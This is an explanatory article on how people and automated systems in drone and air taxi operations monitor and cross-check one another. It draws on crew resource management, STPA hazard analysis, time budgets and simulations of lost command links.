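# Cross-checking and monitoring in distributed teams of people and autonomous systems in aviation

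## Distributed aviation teams and why their members check one another

In aviation, monitoring and cross-checking are how the people and machines that share the work of a flight notice one another's errors and failures in time to correct them. Airline pilots have long done this in pairs, side by side in one cockpit. Drone deliveries and electric air taxis spread the work across software and people in several places, so someone has to work out again who monitors what, and with what information.

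In this field, an *agent* is a person or machine that does part of an operation. In a May 2025 NASA paper, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues define a human-machine team as one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to reach a collective goal. Other researchers call this a human-autonomy team. Such a team is *distributed* when its members work in different places and hold different information.

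### One delivery and the agents who share it

A drone might carry a parcel from a depot on the edge of a city to a house several kilometres away, out of sight of anyone at the depot. Six agents would have a part in this flight, though one company may fill several of the roles.

| Agent | Work in this flight | Information at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard software | Steers the drone along its route; starts a return or a landing if a measurement leaves its limits | Position, speed, motor condition and battery voltage, from the drone's own sensors |
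| Remote pilot | Watches the flight from a control room and answers for it; can order a hold, a diversion or a landing | Whatever reaches the control-room screens |
| Fleet operator | Chooses the drone and battery for each order; schedules flights and maintenance | Repair records, battery age, the orders still to come |
| Traffic service provider | Shares flight plans between operators and helps keep their aircraft apart | The planned routes of the operators it serves |
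| Landing-site operator | Loads the parcel, fits the battery, keeps people off the pad | The state of the pad, the load and the parked drone |
| Air traffic controller | Keeps conventional aircraft apart; permits or refuses flights in controlled airspace | The radar picture and the intentions of conventional pilots |

The remote pilot and the drone exchange data over a *command link*, a radio or data connection that can slow down or fail. The controller may have no role in a delivery that stays low and far from airports. Under a rule proposed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for flights beyond the operator's sight, drones would fly at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An air taxi flight involves much the same team, with a passenger terminal instead of the depot and perhaps a pilot aboard. Neogi and colleagues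 describe air taxis designed for one pilot or none that would fly low over dense cities with less distance between aircraft.

Suppose the drone's battery has lost part of its capacity. The fleet operator's records show that the battery is old. The software measures a normal voltage on the pad. The person loading the drone can feel that the parcel is heavy, and the traffic service provider has just lengthened the route to keep clear of a helicopter. None of these facts is alarming alone, but together they may mean that the drone cannot get home. Neogi and colleagues summarise a Penn State simulation of this kind of fault, in which a delivery drone with a degraded battery would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight if nobody detected the problem.

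### Checking in the two-pilot cockpit

*Monitoring* means watching a process, or another agent's work, to notice when something needs correcting. *Cross-checking* is narrower and means examining and questioning another agent's information, decision or action. A remote pilot who watches the battery gauge is monitoring. If the pilot then asks the depot why the gauge reads full when the battery came off the charger early, the pilot is cross-checking, which requires a second piece of information to compare with the first.

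Airliner pilots divide this work between two roles. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot, while the *pilot monitoring* monitors the aircraft and the other pilot's actions and awareness. SKYbrary's *Cross-Checking Process* (2025), an entry in an online reference on aviation safety, lists typical checks. One pilot calculates the take-off performance and the balance of the load, and the other follows the calculation closely or repeats it. One sets the altimeter, the cleared altitude or the route, and the other checks the setting. Both listen to the controller's instructions, and one confirms what the other reads back.

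Airlines teach the habits behind these checks as *crew resource management*, in which crew members share tasks, speak up and check each other's work. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, trace it to accidents such as United Airlines 173, which ran out of fuel, and Eastern Air Lines 401, where a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted the crew. In one of its techniques, "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot states an intended action aloud, such as a right turn, before taking it. The other pilot confirms that the action fits the current plan, and both then watch whether the aircraft responds as expected.

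A second pilot sometimes corrects the first pilot's mistake in time to prevent an accident. According to SKYbrary, an Embraer E190 lost airspeed after taking off from Honiara in February 2024, and at first neither pilot noticed. One pilot then noticed and partly retracted the flaps, which made a loss of control more likely. The other pilot recognised the correct response and carried it out.

Checks between pilots also fail. The largest body of evidence on this is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers who studied two-pilot jets. The group found cross-verification errors in almost 60% of the 26 accidents it reviewed, more than twice the share that trained observers recorded on ordinary flights. Pilots had failed to check items such as flight management computer entries, altitude selections, take-off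 data and altimeter settings. The comparison between accidents and ordinary flights is rough because the accident figure comes from investigators' reconstructions and the other from observers' notes. The errors on ordinary flights also show that a missed check usually does no harm.

Air traffic controllers already do some checking of pilots from the ground. In December 2023 a Boeing 737 crew broke off an approach to London Stansted without setting the altitude at which to stop climbing. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was already climbing through that altitude when the controller alerted them. At Toulouse the previous July, an Airbus A320 took off from the wrong intersection with 500 metres less runway than it needed, and neither the crew nor the tower controller noticed. According to SKYbrary, which records both events, controllers can check on pilots only as far as their own workload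 allows.

### What a split or smaller crew loses

Shively and colleagues recount how airlines reduced their crews as computers took over the navigator's work and, with the help of more reliable machinery, the flight engineer's. Removing the second pilot goes further, because that pilot's work includes checking the first. Neogi and colleagues acknowledge that one pilot with advanced automation may have advantages over one pilot in a simpler aircraft, but such a pilot still lacks a colleague and the crew resource management practices that depend on having one.

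Two pilots in a cockpit look at the same instruments, hear the same radio calls and feel the same vibration, and one can confirm the other's intention with a nod. A remote pilot and a loader at the depot share none of this, so they have to tell each other in messages what a cockpit crew would notice by being there. Cockpit crews also learn to watch both the aircraft and each other's workload and mental state, and to take over tasks from a colleague who has too many. But a remote pilot alone in a control room may become overloaded without anyone noticing.

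Software can do some of the absent colleague's work if it is designed to. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a 2026 conference that automation should report what it is doing and why, and should request help as it nears its limits. She added that most automation cannot detect those limits (Aerospace America, 2026). The human partner then has to discover them by watching the automation.

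### Who acts and who answers

An agent has *authority* for an action when the operation assigns it that action, and *responsibility* when it must answer for the outcome, whoever carries out the action. U.S. federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command answerable for the flight. Pritchett concluded in the same talk that a person can delegate authority to a machine, and can revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. According to Aerospace America, this also holds for a remote pilot, however much automation is in use. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had earlier urged airlines to stress in their policies that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times.

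If the delivery drone's software picks a detour around a storm, the software has the authority but the remote pilot has the responsibility. Neogi and colleagues call this an *authority-responsibility mismatch*, and it gives the pilot the additional task of monitoring the detour. Researchers disagree about how well people can do this kind of monitoring, but the pilot has good legal reason to try.

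The proposed American drone rule would change who is responsible for drone operations. Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye ‘Beyond Visual Line of Sight’ Drone Operations Rule* describes two positions, neither of which would require a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. People would still be responsible, but the supervisor might not be the person watching the aircraft and would then rely on the coordinator's checks as well as on the software.

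### Why the checks are necessary

Apart from any legal duty, team members check one another because equipment breaks and people make mistakes, even on ordinary days. People mishear messages, forget steps and misread situations, especially under time pressure. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that observers on normal airline flights recorded an equipment malfunction as a threat on 20% of the flights. Most malfunctions don't lead to an accident or incident, but the crew has to notice and deal with each one.

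Information is also scattered, as the drone's battery showed, and goes out of date. In the same observations, only one flight in ten went entirely as the crew had first planned it and entered it in the flight computer. Some holding patterns in the computers' databases are wrong from the start, so pilots have to compare the selected pattern with other sources, which may be on a different chart from the one in use. In a distributed team, a change has to reach everyone whose work depends on it, and a cross-check is one way for a member to discover a change that did not reach them.

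Designers do not foresee every hazard. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 went out of control for a time north-west of Perth. A software anomaly had let the flight computer and autopilot receive readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the crew's documents gave no specific guidance for the situation. Neogi and colleagues argue that no design process will ever identify all the hazards of a complex system in an open environment, and that recovery from the ones it misses currently depends mainly on people.

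They support the argument with two figures from the 2013 study. They write that equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the "major incidents" in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe, and that in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. The first figure is consistent with the study, in which the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported malfunctions in "over 50%" of major incidents. The group defined these as events that a formal board investigated but that did not meet the definition of an accident. There were only 20 of them, so 55% is 11 incidents.

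The second figure, 45%, is less certain because it can be read in two ways. The working group counted failures without a checklist or procedure as "failures unanticipated by designers", and it reported such categories as shares of all events of a given type. On that basis, 45% would be nine of the 20 major incidents. In NASA's wording, it is a share of the malfunction cases, which would be about five of 11. Both readings support the claim that crews meet failures for which nobody has written instructions, but the counts differ by nearly a factor of two, and neither reading gives a rate for aviation at large. The working group also cautioned that boards had opened many of these investigations because an unexpected failure had occurred, which raises both percentages.

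In the 2013 study, investigators identified malfunctions as a factor in 15% of accidents (roughly four of 26), a smaller share than in major incidents. Aerospace America, reporting on Pritchett's talk, wrote that pilots faced a technical failure they could not resolve in "just over half of accidents", but that figure resembles the study's result for major incidents, in which the pilots succeeded. The 15% figure is safer to use for accidents. All of these cases involved jets with two pilots aboard, so they don't show how one remote pilot would have handled the same failures.

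Noticing a failure does not always help. Neogi and colleagues write that if the flight control system of an eight-rotor air taxi suffers a catastrophic fault, it is unclear what a pilot could do to recover the aircraft. Monitoring is worth the effort when a person or another system has a remedy and enough time to apply it.

### Which operations are new, and which are flying

Neogi and colleagues point out that American airworthiness rules are based on the assumption that an aircraft is the tool of one or more pilots who are responsible for its safe operation. The further an operation departs from this assumption, the more novel it is. A delivery drone departs from it because the pilot is on the ground. An air taxi may depart from it even with a pilot aboard, if automation does much of the flying that a helicopter pilot would do by hand. The departure is greatest in an *m:N operation*, in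 which *m* people together supervise *N* aircraft, because nobody gives any one aircraft undivided attention.

Drones already fly beyond their operators' sight in the United States under a patchwork of waivers and exemptions, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's association, AUVSI. In 2025 the FAA also reviewed m:N flights by small drones case by case, according to Neogi and colleagues. The proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight for package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses. A companion proposal, Part 146, would certify the companies that provide automated data services for these flights.

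As of 3 December 2026 the FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that it had been under federal regulatory review since 10 July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December. One disputed provision would require a conventional aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone in some circumstances. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between the two kinds of aircraft. Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, reported in August that the second phase of an FAA programme called BEYOND is to examine drone operations at airports, in controlled airspace and across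 borders.

Air taxis, like any new type of civil aircraft, need a type certificate before they can enter service. In May 2025, Neogi and colleagues still considered certifying the automation a critical barrier. They recommended that new human-machine teams start with work such as wildfire fighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to an unknown risk would also benefit most from the flights.

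## Listing the situations to catch and the time there is to catch them

Whoever designs the monitoring needs a list of the situations somebody must notice, with a time limit for each. For example, a warning about a weak battery comes too late if the drone has already flown past the last place it could land.

### Starting from events

One way to build the list is to collect the events that disrupt flights. *Modeling Contingency Management in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management* (Barrett and Ijtsma, 2021) sorts disruptions to drone traffic into five classes: the failure of a critical component such as a radar, the loss of contact with a drone, a change in the weather, an outside emergency such as a fire, and an aircraft or object that does not follow its expected plan. *Contingency Management Concept Generation for U-Space System* (Altun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists failures aboard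 a single aircraft that an earlier project had covered, including the loss of an engine, satellite navigation or electrical power, alone or together.

Altun and colleagues recommend that planners then estimate each event's effect and probability, and consult experts about events nobody has seen before. Planners don't plan for events they judge unrealistic. This keeps the list short, but for a new kind of operation they have little history to help them judge what is realistic. The filter would also miss combinations such as the delivery drone's old battery, heavy parcel and lengthened route.

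An event alone doesn't determine what somebody has to notice. Barrett and Ijtsma talked aviation experts through a radar failure west of Columbus, Ohio, as a drone carrying a liver for transplant, a police drone and an airliner were about to pass close together. The experts saw a choice between closing the airspace, which would force the flights to reroute, and letting them continue. The choice depended on whether anyone could still monitor the distances between the aircraft. The dangerous situation was therefore a set of converging aircraft that nobody could monitor, and a failed radar is only one possible cause.

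### STPA on one landing

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a dangerous situation and works back to its causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Fault tree analysis, a more traditional method in aircraft certification, traces an accident back to failures. Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, object that fault trees leave out people, software and the interactions between them. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which applies STPA to electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites earlier uses on spacecraft, a British rail project and the transfer of liquefied gas between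 ships.

The method has four steps. In the example that follows, a delivery drone returns to its depot and lands on a pad where people load parcels. The example and its figures are invented.

The analyst first lists the losses that the operation must avoid, here injury to a person and destruction of the drone. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the drone comes within two metres of a person". "The camera fails" is a possible cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from causes may overlook some of them. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, in this case that the drone must stay at least two metres from people. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level.

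The next step is to draw who controls what. The remote pilot goes at the top, the onboard software below, and the drone's motors at the bottom. Commands such as "land" and "hold" run downwards, while feedback such as the camera picture and the battery level runs upwards. The landing-site operator goes to one side and can tell the pilot by radio whether the pad is clear. The drawing alone may reveal a fault in the design. For example, the pilot might be able to stop the descent but not see the gate the loaders walk through, while a loader can see the whole pad but can't stop the drone.

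The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| Way the command can be unsafe | The pilot's "hold" command at the depot |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot does not order a hold while the drone is descending towards a person on the pad |
| Given | The pilot orders a hold when the pad is clear and the battery has only enough charge for an immediate landing |
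| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot orders a hold after the drone has come too low to stop above the person |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pilot ends the hold while the person is still on the pad |

Each entry describes the actual circumstances and leaves out what the pilot believes about them. It can therefore go on the monitoring list, because a checker has to detect the person on the pad regardless of what the pilot thinks is there.

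The analyst considers beliefs in the last step, when working out how each unsafe command could come about. In the handbook's example, an airliner's wheels may briefly stop turning during a skid, and the automatic brake computer may interpret the zero reading as a stopped aircraft. The computer then fails to brake, although the sensor measured the wheel speed correctly. At the depot, a loader might step onto the pad just after the pilot last looked at it, the radio warning might arrive late, or the pilot might be watching another drone. The pilot might also order the hold in time, but the command link might fail before the order reaches the drone.

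These causes call for different remedies. A better camera would not help with a failed link. A rule could forbid the software to take the drone below ten metres without a "pad clear" signal less than five seconds old. This would cover the late warning, the distracted pilot and the failed link, provided that the pad sends the signal directly to the drone.

The STPA handbook describes the four types of unsafe command as provably complete, but analysts must still identify the circumstances that make each command unsafe, and they may miss some. STPA assigns no probabilities, and it keeps an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. The list can be long, so the handbook recommends tracing every entry back to a loss and ranking the entries by how serious that loss is.

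### Unsafe combinations of actions in a team

Basic STPA examines one controller's commands at a time, but two agents in a team can each act sensibly and still cause harm together. For example, the pilot may order a hold because a person is on the pad while the software starts a landing because the battery is low.

Researchers at MIT and NASA extended the method to cover such cases. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) identifies nine patterns, called dynamics, in how several agents control something together. The table applies them to drone and air taxi flights.

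| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The pilot and the software work from matching pictures of the flight and of each other's next step |
| Lateral coordination | Two air taxis exchange their intentions, and neither commands the other |
| Mutually closing control loops | The loader watches the pad and the pilot commands the drone, so control of the landing needs both |
| Shared authority | Both the pilot and the software can order a landing |
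| Transfer of authority | One remote pilot hands a drone to another at a change of shift |
| Dynamic authority | The software may choose a new destination only while the link is down |
| Dynamic hierarchy | In an emergency the remote pilot directs the fleet operator, whose schedule the pilot normally follows |
| Dynamic membership | A police drone enters the area and joins the operation |
| Dynamic connectivity | The command link fails and later returns |

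The analyst looks for trouble in each pattern by listing combinations of actions. Suppose two agents can each perform the same two actions, hold and land. Each agent may or may not perform each action, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In one of them, neither agent orders a hold because each expects the other to do it. A pair of actions can also occur in eight possible orders, depending on whether one agent starts or ends its action before the other starts or ends its own. The analyst then considers what circumstances would make each combination or order hazardous.

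The number of combinations grows fast. Six agents with two actions each would produce 2¹², or 4,096, even without counting differences in timing or circumstances. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that groups the combinations and automates part of the search.

Their work includes a simpler monitoring example from an earlier STPA study. An automated fleet controller proposes a course of action, and a human operator must approve it. The operator approves the plan too late for it to serve the mission, because the controller updates its proposals so often that the operator never finishes reviewing them. Asking the operator to review more carefully would lengthen the delay.

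Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the extended method, STPA-Teaming, to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single case analysed by the method's developer, and a second look at any system may turn up something new. A separate team extended STPA to coordination in another way. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies that version to multi-drone missions by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observers of these missions recorded degraded communication, unclear roles, and people and machines working towards different intentions. These problems match several of the nine dynamics.

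Kopeikin and colleagues examined 101 interactions between agents in the aerospace literature to see how common the dynamics are. The set ranged from drone light shows and formation flying to proposals for a ground station that would assist an airliner's only pilot. The researchers recorded which dynamics each interaction had and features of its structure, such as whether the agents exchange messages or only observe each other, and whether they were designed together or first meet in operation. An air taxi and a traffic service provider from different companies could easily meet for the first time in operation.

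Interactions in systems not yet in service tended to show more of the dynamics than interactions in systems already in use. Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the sample is not representative, and Neogi and colleagues explain that most of the systems came from a review of the literature on teaming, where team-like designs are bound to be common. Designers may also simplify proposed systems before building them. Still, the survey shows that engineers are designing systems with each of the nine dynamics, so a hazard analysis that ignores them will be incomplete for at least some new aircraft.

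### What a verified model leaves out

Engineers can prove mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every situation the model contains. Sun and Fleming, who did the Iowa State part of NASA's research programme on human-machine teams, point out that such a proof does not cover situations missing from the model. Suppose a model of the depot assumes that the "pad clear" signal always arrives within a second. Even if engineers correctly prove that the drone in this model never lands on an occupied pad, a signal delayed by ten seconds could still lead to an injury. Engineers may also choose the wrong property to prove, since a proof that the drone keeps its distance from other aircraft does not protect the loader.

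Sun and Fleming propose STPA+, a method that derives the design from the hazards instead of analysing a finished design. One of its rules is to record each limit in the model together with the assumptions under which it holds. Their example is an air taxi that must descend to a landing site at a constant angle. The aircraft can hold angles within a certain range only if its battery is above a given level and the crosswind is below a given speed. A second range depends on the payload and the ground elevation. The landing site also sets a minimum angle to keep the aircraft away from a neighbouring pad, but this minimum applies only in normal operation. When the site opens its emergency pad, the aircraft has to descend more steeply. A safe angle must satisfy all three limits, and it is safe only while all five assumptions hold.

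The assumptions about battery level, crosswind, payload, elevation and pad status are all candidates for the monitoring list. The aircraft can measure battery level and crosswind itself, but the landing-site operator is the one who knows that the emergency pad has opened.

STPA+ covers dangerous situations that arise without any component failing, and Sun and Fleming leave failures to existing methods. They illustrate it with worked examples, such as a car merging into traffic, but do not compare how many scenarios it and ordinary STPA find. It gives an analyst more places to look for omissions but cannot show that none remain.

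### The time budget

Every situation on the list has a deadline. The team will catch it in time only if

*noticing + diagnosing + agreeing + acting + aircraft response < time to harm*

The time to harm starts when the problem begins, which may be well before any alarm. Noticing ends when an agent detects that something is wrong, and diagnosing ends when that agent identifies the problem. Agreeing covers the messages and approvals needed to choose a remedy. After someone enters the command, the aircraft still needs time to turn, slow down or climb.

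Suppose an air taxi loses its command link and diverts across the path of another, which is flying at 50 metres per second (180 km/h). The second aircraft is 9 km from the point where the two would come too close, so the time to harm is 180 seconds. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Time | Distance the second aircraft flies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the link has failed | 20 s | 1.0 km |
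| Diagnosing: ruling out a brief dropout, finding where the aircraft will go | 25 s | 1.25 km |
| Agreeing on a new route for the second aircraft | 90 s | 4.5 km |
| Acting: entering the new route | 10 s | 0.5 km |
| Aircraft response | 15 s | 0.75 km |
| Total | 160 s | 8.0 km |

The team succeeds with 20 seconds to spare. If the remote pilot is busy and takes 45 seconds to notice the failure, the total rises to 185 seconds and the team is too late. If the two aircraft were flying straight at each other at the same speed, a 9 km gap would close in 90 seconds, and the negotiation alone would take all of that time. A designer needs the slow times as well as the typical ones, because a budget that only just balances on average durations will fail in roughly half of all cases.

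A manoeuvre cannot always start early. Sun and Fleming divide the time before a manoeuvre into periods when it must start, when it can start and when it must not start. A car on a merging lane must start to merge before the lane runs out, but must not start while there is no gap in the traffic. If no gap opens on the last stretch of the lane, the driver can no longer merge safely. An air taxi that had to turn before a crossing would be in the same position if another aircraft stayed alongside it. The conflict would have to be noticed earlier, while the turn was still possible, because faster reactions after that would not help.

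The sum also shows when a person cannot correct a failure. Neogi and colleagues write that a safety assessment that relies on the pilot to correct a failure should account for the pilot's response time. The pilot also needs to understand the situation and to have kept up the necessary skill. If the pilot lacks the time, understanding or skill, the assessment may have to rely on something else.

*UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a 2012 student project at George Mason University, used repeated random simulation to estimate the probability that an air traffic controller could predict the first manoeuvre of an aircraft that had lost its link. Its model also determined whether the controller had recognised the lost link before the aircraft began to manoeuvre. A designer could change the timing of the procedure and run the model again.

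### Simulating the work as well as the aircraft

A sum of five durations doesn't account for several agents working at once, one agent's delay holding up another, or the aircraft moving while they work. *Work Models that Compute* (WMC) is a simulation framework that represents the work and the flight together. Researchers used it for air traffic management and space operations before applying it to drones and air taxis. The Penn State study of the degraded drone battery also used it.

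A WMC model has three kinds of element. *Resources* are facts about the world, such as an aircraft's altitude or a radar's status. *Actions* are pieces of work that take some resources as input and change others. Each action contains a rule for when it next has to happen. The landing action, for instance, recurs more often as an aircraft nears the ground. *Agents* carry out the actions that the modeller assigns to them. Because the model stores the work separately from the agents, a designer can move an action from a pilot to the software and rerun the same scenario.

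The framework can also add a monitoring action for the responsible agent at every authority-responsibility mismatch. Barrett and Ijtsma used this feature to compare two ways of handling the radar failure near Columbus. A human supervisor did most of the work in one version, while in the other software did it and the supervisor remained responsible. The automated version produced more monitoring and more information exchange. The extra monitoring follows partly from the framework's own rule, so the result is not independent evidence that automation adds to people's work. The simulation's contribution is to show when the monitoring would compete with the supervisor's other tasks.

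WMC models usually assume perfect agents, who make no mistakes and start each action as soon as it is due, although the action still takes time. They never mishear a message, overlook an alert or put off a task because others are waiting. This assumption is useful because, if a procedure fails even with perfect agents, human error cannot be the explanation. But it also leaves out the ways people rescue a bad procedure, such as telephoning someone directly instead of waiting for the official message.

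### A lost command link over Dallas

In 2025, researchers working under a NASA contract published a WMC simulation of five air taxis over the Dallas area in which one lost its command link. Before the failure, the flight plans kept all five safely apart.

| Call sign | Pilot | Route | At the start of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helio | Remote | Frisco to Dallas | In flight; loses its link later |
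| Hyper | Remote | Dallas to Frisco | Taking off |
| Vista | On board | Dallas to Garland | In flight |
| Black | On board | Garland to Dallas | Departs after about 170 seconds |
| Venus | On board | Garland to Frisco | Departs after about 350 seconds |

The published plans for air taxi operations did not settle what Helio should do next. It could continue along its approved route, which the planners had already cleared of conflicts. American rules are similar for conventional aircraft that lose radio contact on an instrument flight. On a long flight, however, an aircraft that nobody could command would stay in the air for a long time. Helio could instead divert to a nearer landing site, which would shorten the flight but might take it across other aircraft's routes.

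The other aircraft also had two options. They could keep to their plans and rely on their own equipment to detect and avoid Helio, or change route early to give it more room. The researchers simulated the four possible pairings, along with a baseline in which no link failed.

When the link failed, Helio's remote pilot had to confirm the failure and alert the traffic service provider, which would tell others about it and share Helio's expected path. The pilots, fleet operators, traffic service provider and landing-site operators would then negotiate new routes. Meanwhile, Helio's software automatically started its stored plan 20 seconds after detecting the loss. The researchers' model included monitoring actions for much of the automated work, but could not include any for this manoeuvre because the failed link had cut the remote pilot off from the aircraft.

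In the run where Helio diverted and the others made room, Vista was supposed to wait in a holding pattern while Helio passed in front. When the plan was proposed, Vista was between the two waypoints where it was to wait. Vista's pilot, its fleet operator, the traffic service provider and the landing-site operator all had to agree. By the time they did, Vista had flown on along its old route, and the new route no longer fitted its position. Although every agent had followed the procedure, the two aircraft risked coming too close at the landing site, and Vista would have had to break off its landing.

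After a 90-second negotiation at the illustrative speed of 50 metres per second, the aircraft would be 4.5 km from the position on which the new route was based. Sun and Fleming call this type of error "time coupling" and recommend calculating the plan from where the aircraft will be when the plan takes effect. The Dallas researchers reached the same conclusion and called for a minimum negotiation time in every change of route, but nobody had yet defined one for short, low flights. A fixed allowance would help only if the team also discarded any plan that took longer to approve, because that plan would also be out of date.

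The researchers also measured taskload as the average number of actions per agent over the previous 60 seconds. They counted a peak wherever this average rose above the values around it. The run in which Helio diverted and the others responded had at least seven peaks. Hyper's remote pilot, the traffic service provider and the landing site had additional peaks in both versions in which other aircraft changed route. Vista's pilot had an extra peak when Helio diverted, and Black's pilot had one when Helio continued. Helio's own remote pilot, however, had the same number of peaks in every version.

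Leaving the other aircraft on their routes reduced this work, but it relied on their avoidance equipment as the last protection. The researchers suggested that in busy airspace the aircraft may do better to stay on its original route, because a diversion can set off a chain of further changes. This inference is reasonable, but the simulation had only five aircraft, so it did not test the idea in dense traffic.

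In another run, the researchers moved the link failure to 420 seconds, when Helio was close to the waypoint that determined its diversion site. Helio turned suddenly and began to land while its remote pilot was still confirming the failure. It entered the landing site's airspace before the site had received any message, and another aircraft, Vista, was already on approach. The two came too close, and Vista had to break off its landing. Moving the failure left much less time to warn anyone, so a time budget based on one typical moment can fail to cover the worst case.

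The researchers considered faster coordination, a longer wait before the automatic diversion, and more predictable software. A longer wait would give the others time to catch up and avoid disrupting traffic when the link returns within a few seconds, but too long a wait could leave the aircraft without a safe option. More predictable software partly avoids this trade-off. If the landing site already has information about where Helio will go after losing its link, it can start to clear the approach as soon as it is notified of the failure, though the notice must still arrive before the aircraft does.

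The results show how the procedure can fail, but not how often it would. The action durations were experts' best guesses based on present-day operations, the flight model treated each aircraft as a single moving point, and the researchers chose the scenarios. Real people would probably take longer than perfect agents on some steps and might improvise their way past others. Measuring those times would require tests with real operators.

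NASA's *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* simulated procedures for drones that lose their command and control link (LC2L). Researchers flew eleven simulated drones, ten minutes apart, along each of several routes into Fort Worth Alliance Airport, among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights from 18 January 2022. They counted how many aircraft each drone came too close to, and where. Recorded aircraft cannot give way, so this method can find the conflicts that a lost-link procedure would create in real traffic, but it cannot show whether a team would resolve them in time.

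## Deciding who checks whom

Each situation on the monitoring list needs an agent who will notice it within its time limit. The *function allocation*, the division of an operation's tasks among its agents, determines some of these checkers, because an agent who is responsible for another agent's action has to watch it. A designer can work out these checks before anyone builds a control room.

### Finding the checks that a division of work creates

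The designer lists the tasks, marks which agent has authority for each and which has responsibility, and adds a monitoring task for the responsible agent wherever these are different agents. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) point out in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* that a plan showing only who performs each task leaves out this extra work. The responsible agent needs information about the task's outcome and may have to step in.

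The table applies the procedure to one drone delivery. The division of work is invented, and a real operator's would depend on its approvals and contracts.

| Task | Authority | Responsibility | Monitoring task to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the drone and battery | Fleet operator | Remote pilot | Pilot compares the battery's capacity with the energy the flight needs |
| Load the parcel and fit the battery | Landing-site operator | Landing-site operator | None |
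| Fit the route around other operators' flights | Traffic service provider | Remote pilot | Pilot confirms that the drone holds the latest agreed route |
| Order the take-off | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | None |
| Steer along the route | Onboard software | Remote pilot | Pilot compares the drone's track with the route |
| Choose a detour around bad weather | Onboard software | Remote pilot | Pilot checks the detour for distance, energy and traffic |
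| Keep people off the pad | Landing-site operator | Landing-site operator | None |
| Land | Onboard software | Remote pilot | Pilot watches the descent and the pad, ready to order a hold |

The pilot carries out one of the eight tasks but is responsible for six, so the procedure adds five monitoring tasks to the pilot's work. A staffing plan based on the authority column alone would give the pilot only one task. Moving responsibility can also add a monitoring task. If a flight coordinator ordered the take-off and an operations supervisor was responsible for it, as could happen under the proposed American drone rule, the take-off order would need a monitor too.

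The pilot can do a monitoring task listed in the table only if the available information shows that the action is going wrong, and early enough for the pilot to react and the drone to respond. If the pad camera shows a person only in the last two seconds of a descent, the pilot cannot do the monitoring in the last row. The designer could give the loader a button that stops the landing, or change the descent to allow more time.

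Another solution is to make a function so dependable that nobody has to watch it in flight. Many airliners have computers that convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and others that manage the engines. Pilots cannot take over these functions in flight, so the systems are certified with particular care. Pilots can also refuse to take off if they suspect a fault during preflight checks. Most automation, including the autopilot, has not reached this standard, so the pilot has to monitor it.

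The procedure finds only the checks that arise from split responsibility. The loader in the table both fits the battery and is responsible for fitting it, so no mismatch appears, but the loader can still leave a latch open. Similarly, airline crews cross-check altimeter settings because the person responsible for a setting can still get it wrong. The designer should therefore compare the finished table with the hazard list and assign a checker to every situation that still lacks one.

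### Whether each agent can carry its whole load

In 2014, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published five requirements for dividing work between people and machines:

1. Each agent can perform every task it receives.
2. Each agent can perform all its tasks together, under realistic conditions.
3. The division needs only a reasonable amount of coordination.
4. The division suits the timing and dynamics of the work.
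5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before they build technology that would be expensive to change.

The second and third requirements matter most for monitoring. The researchers distinguished *taskwork*, the work an operation requires no matter who does it, from *teamwork*, the coordination that arises because several agents share the work. Monitoring a colleague, passing on information and waiting for a reply are all teamwork. An agent must be able to handle both kinds of work together.

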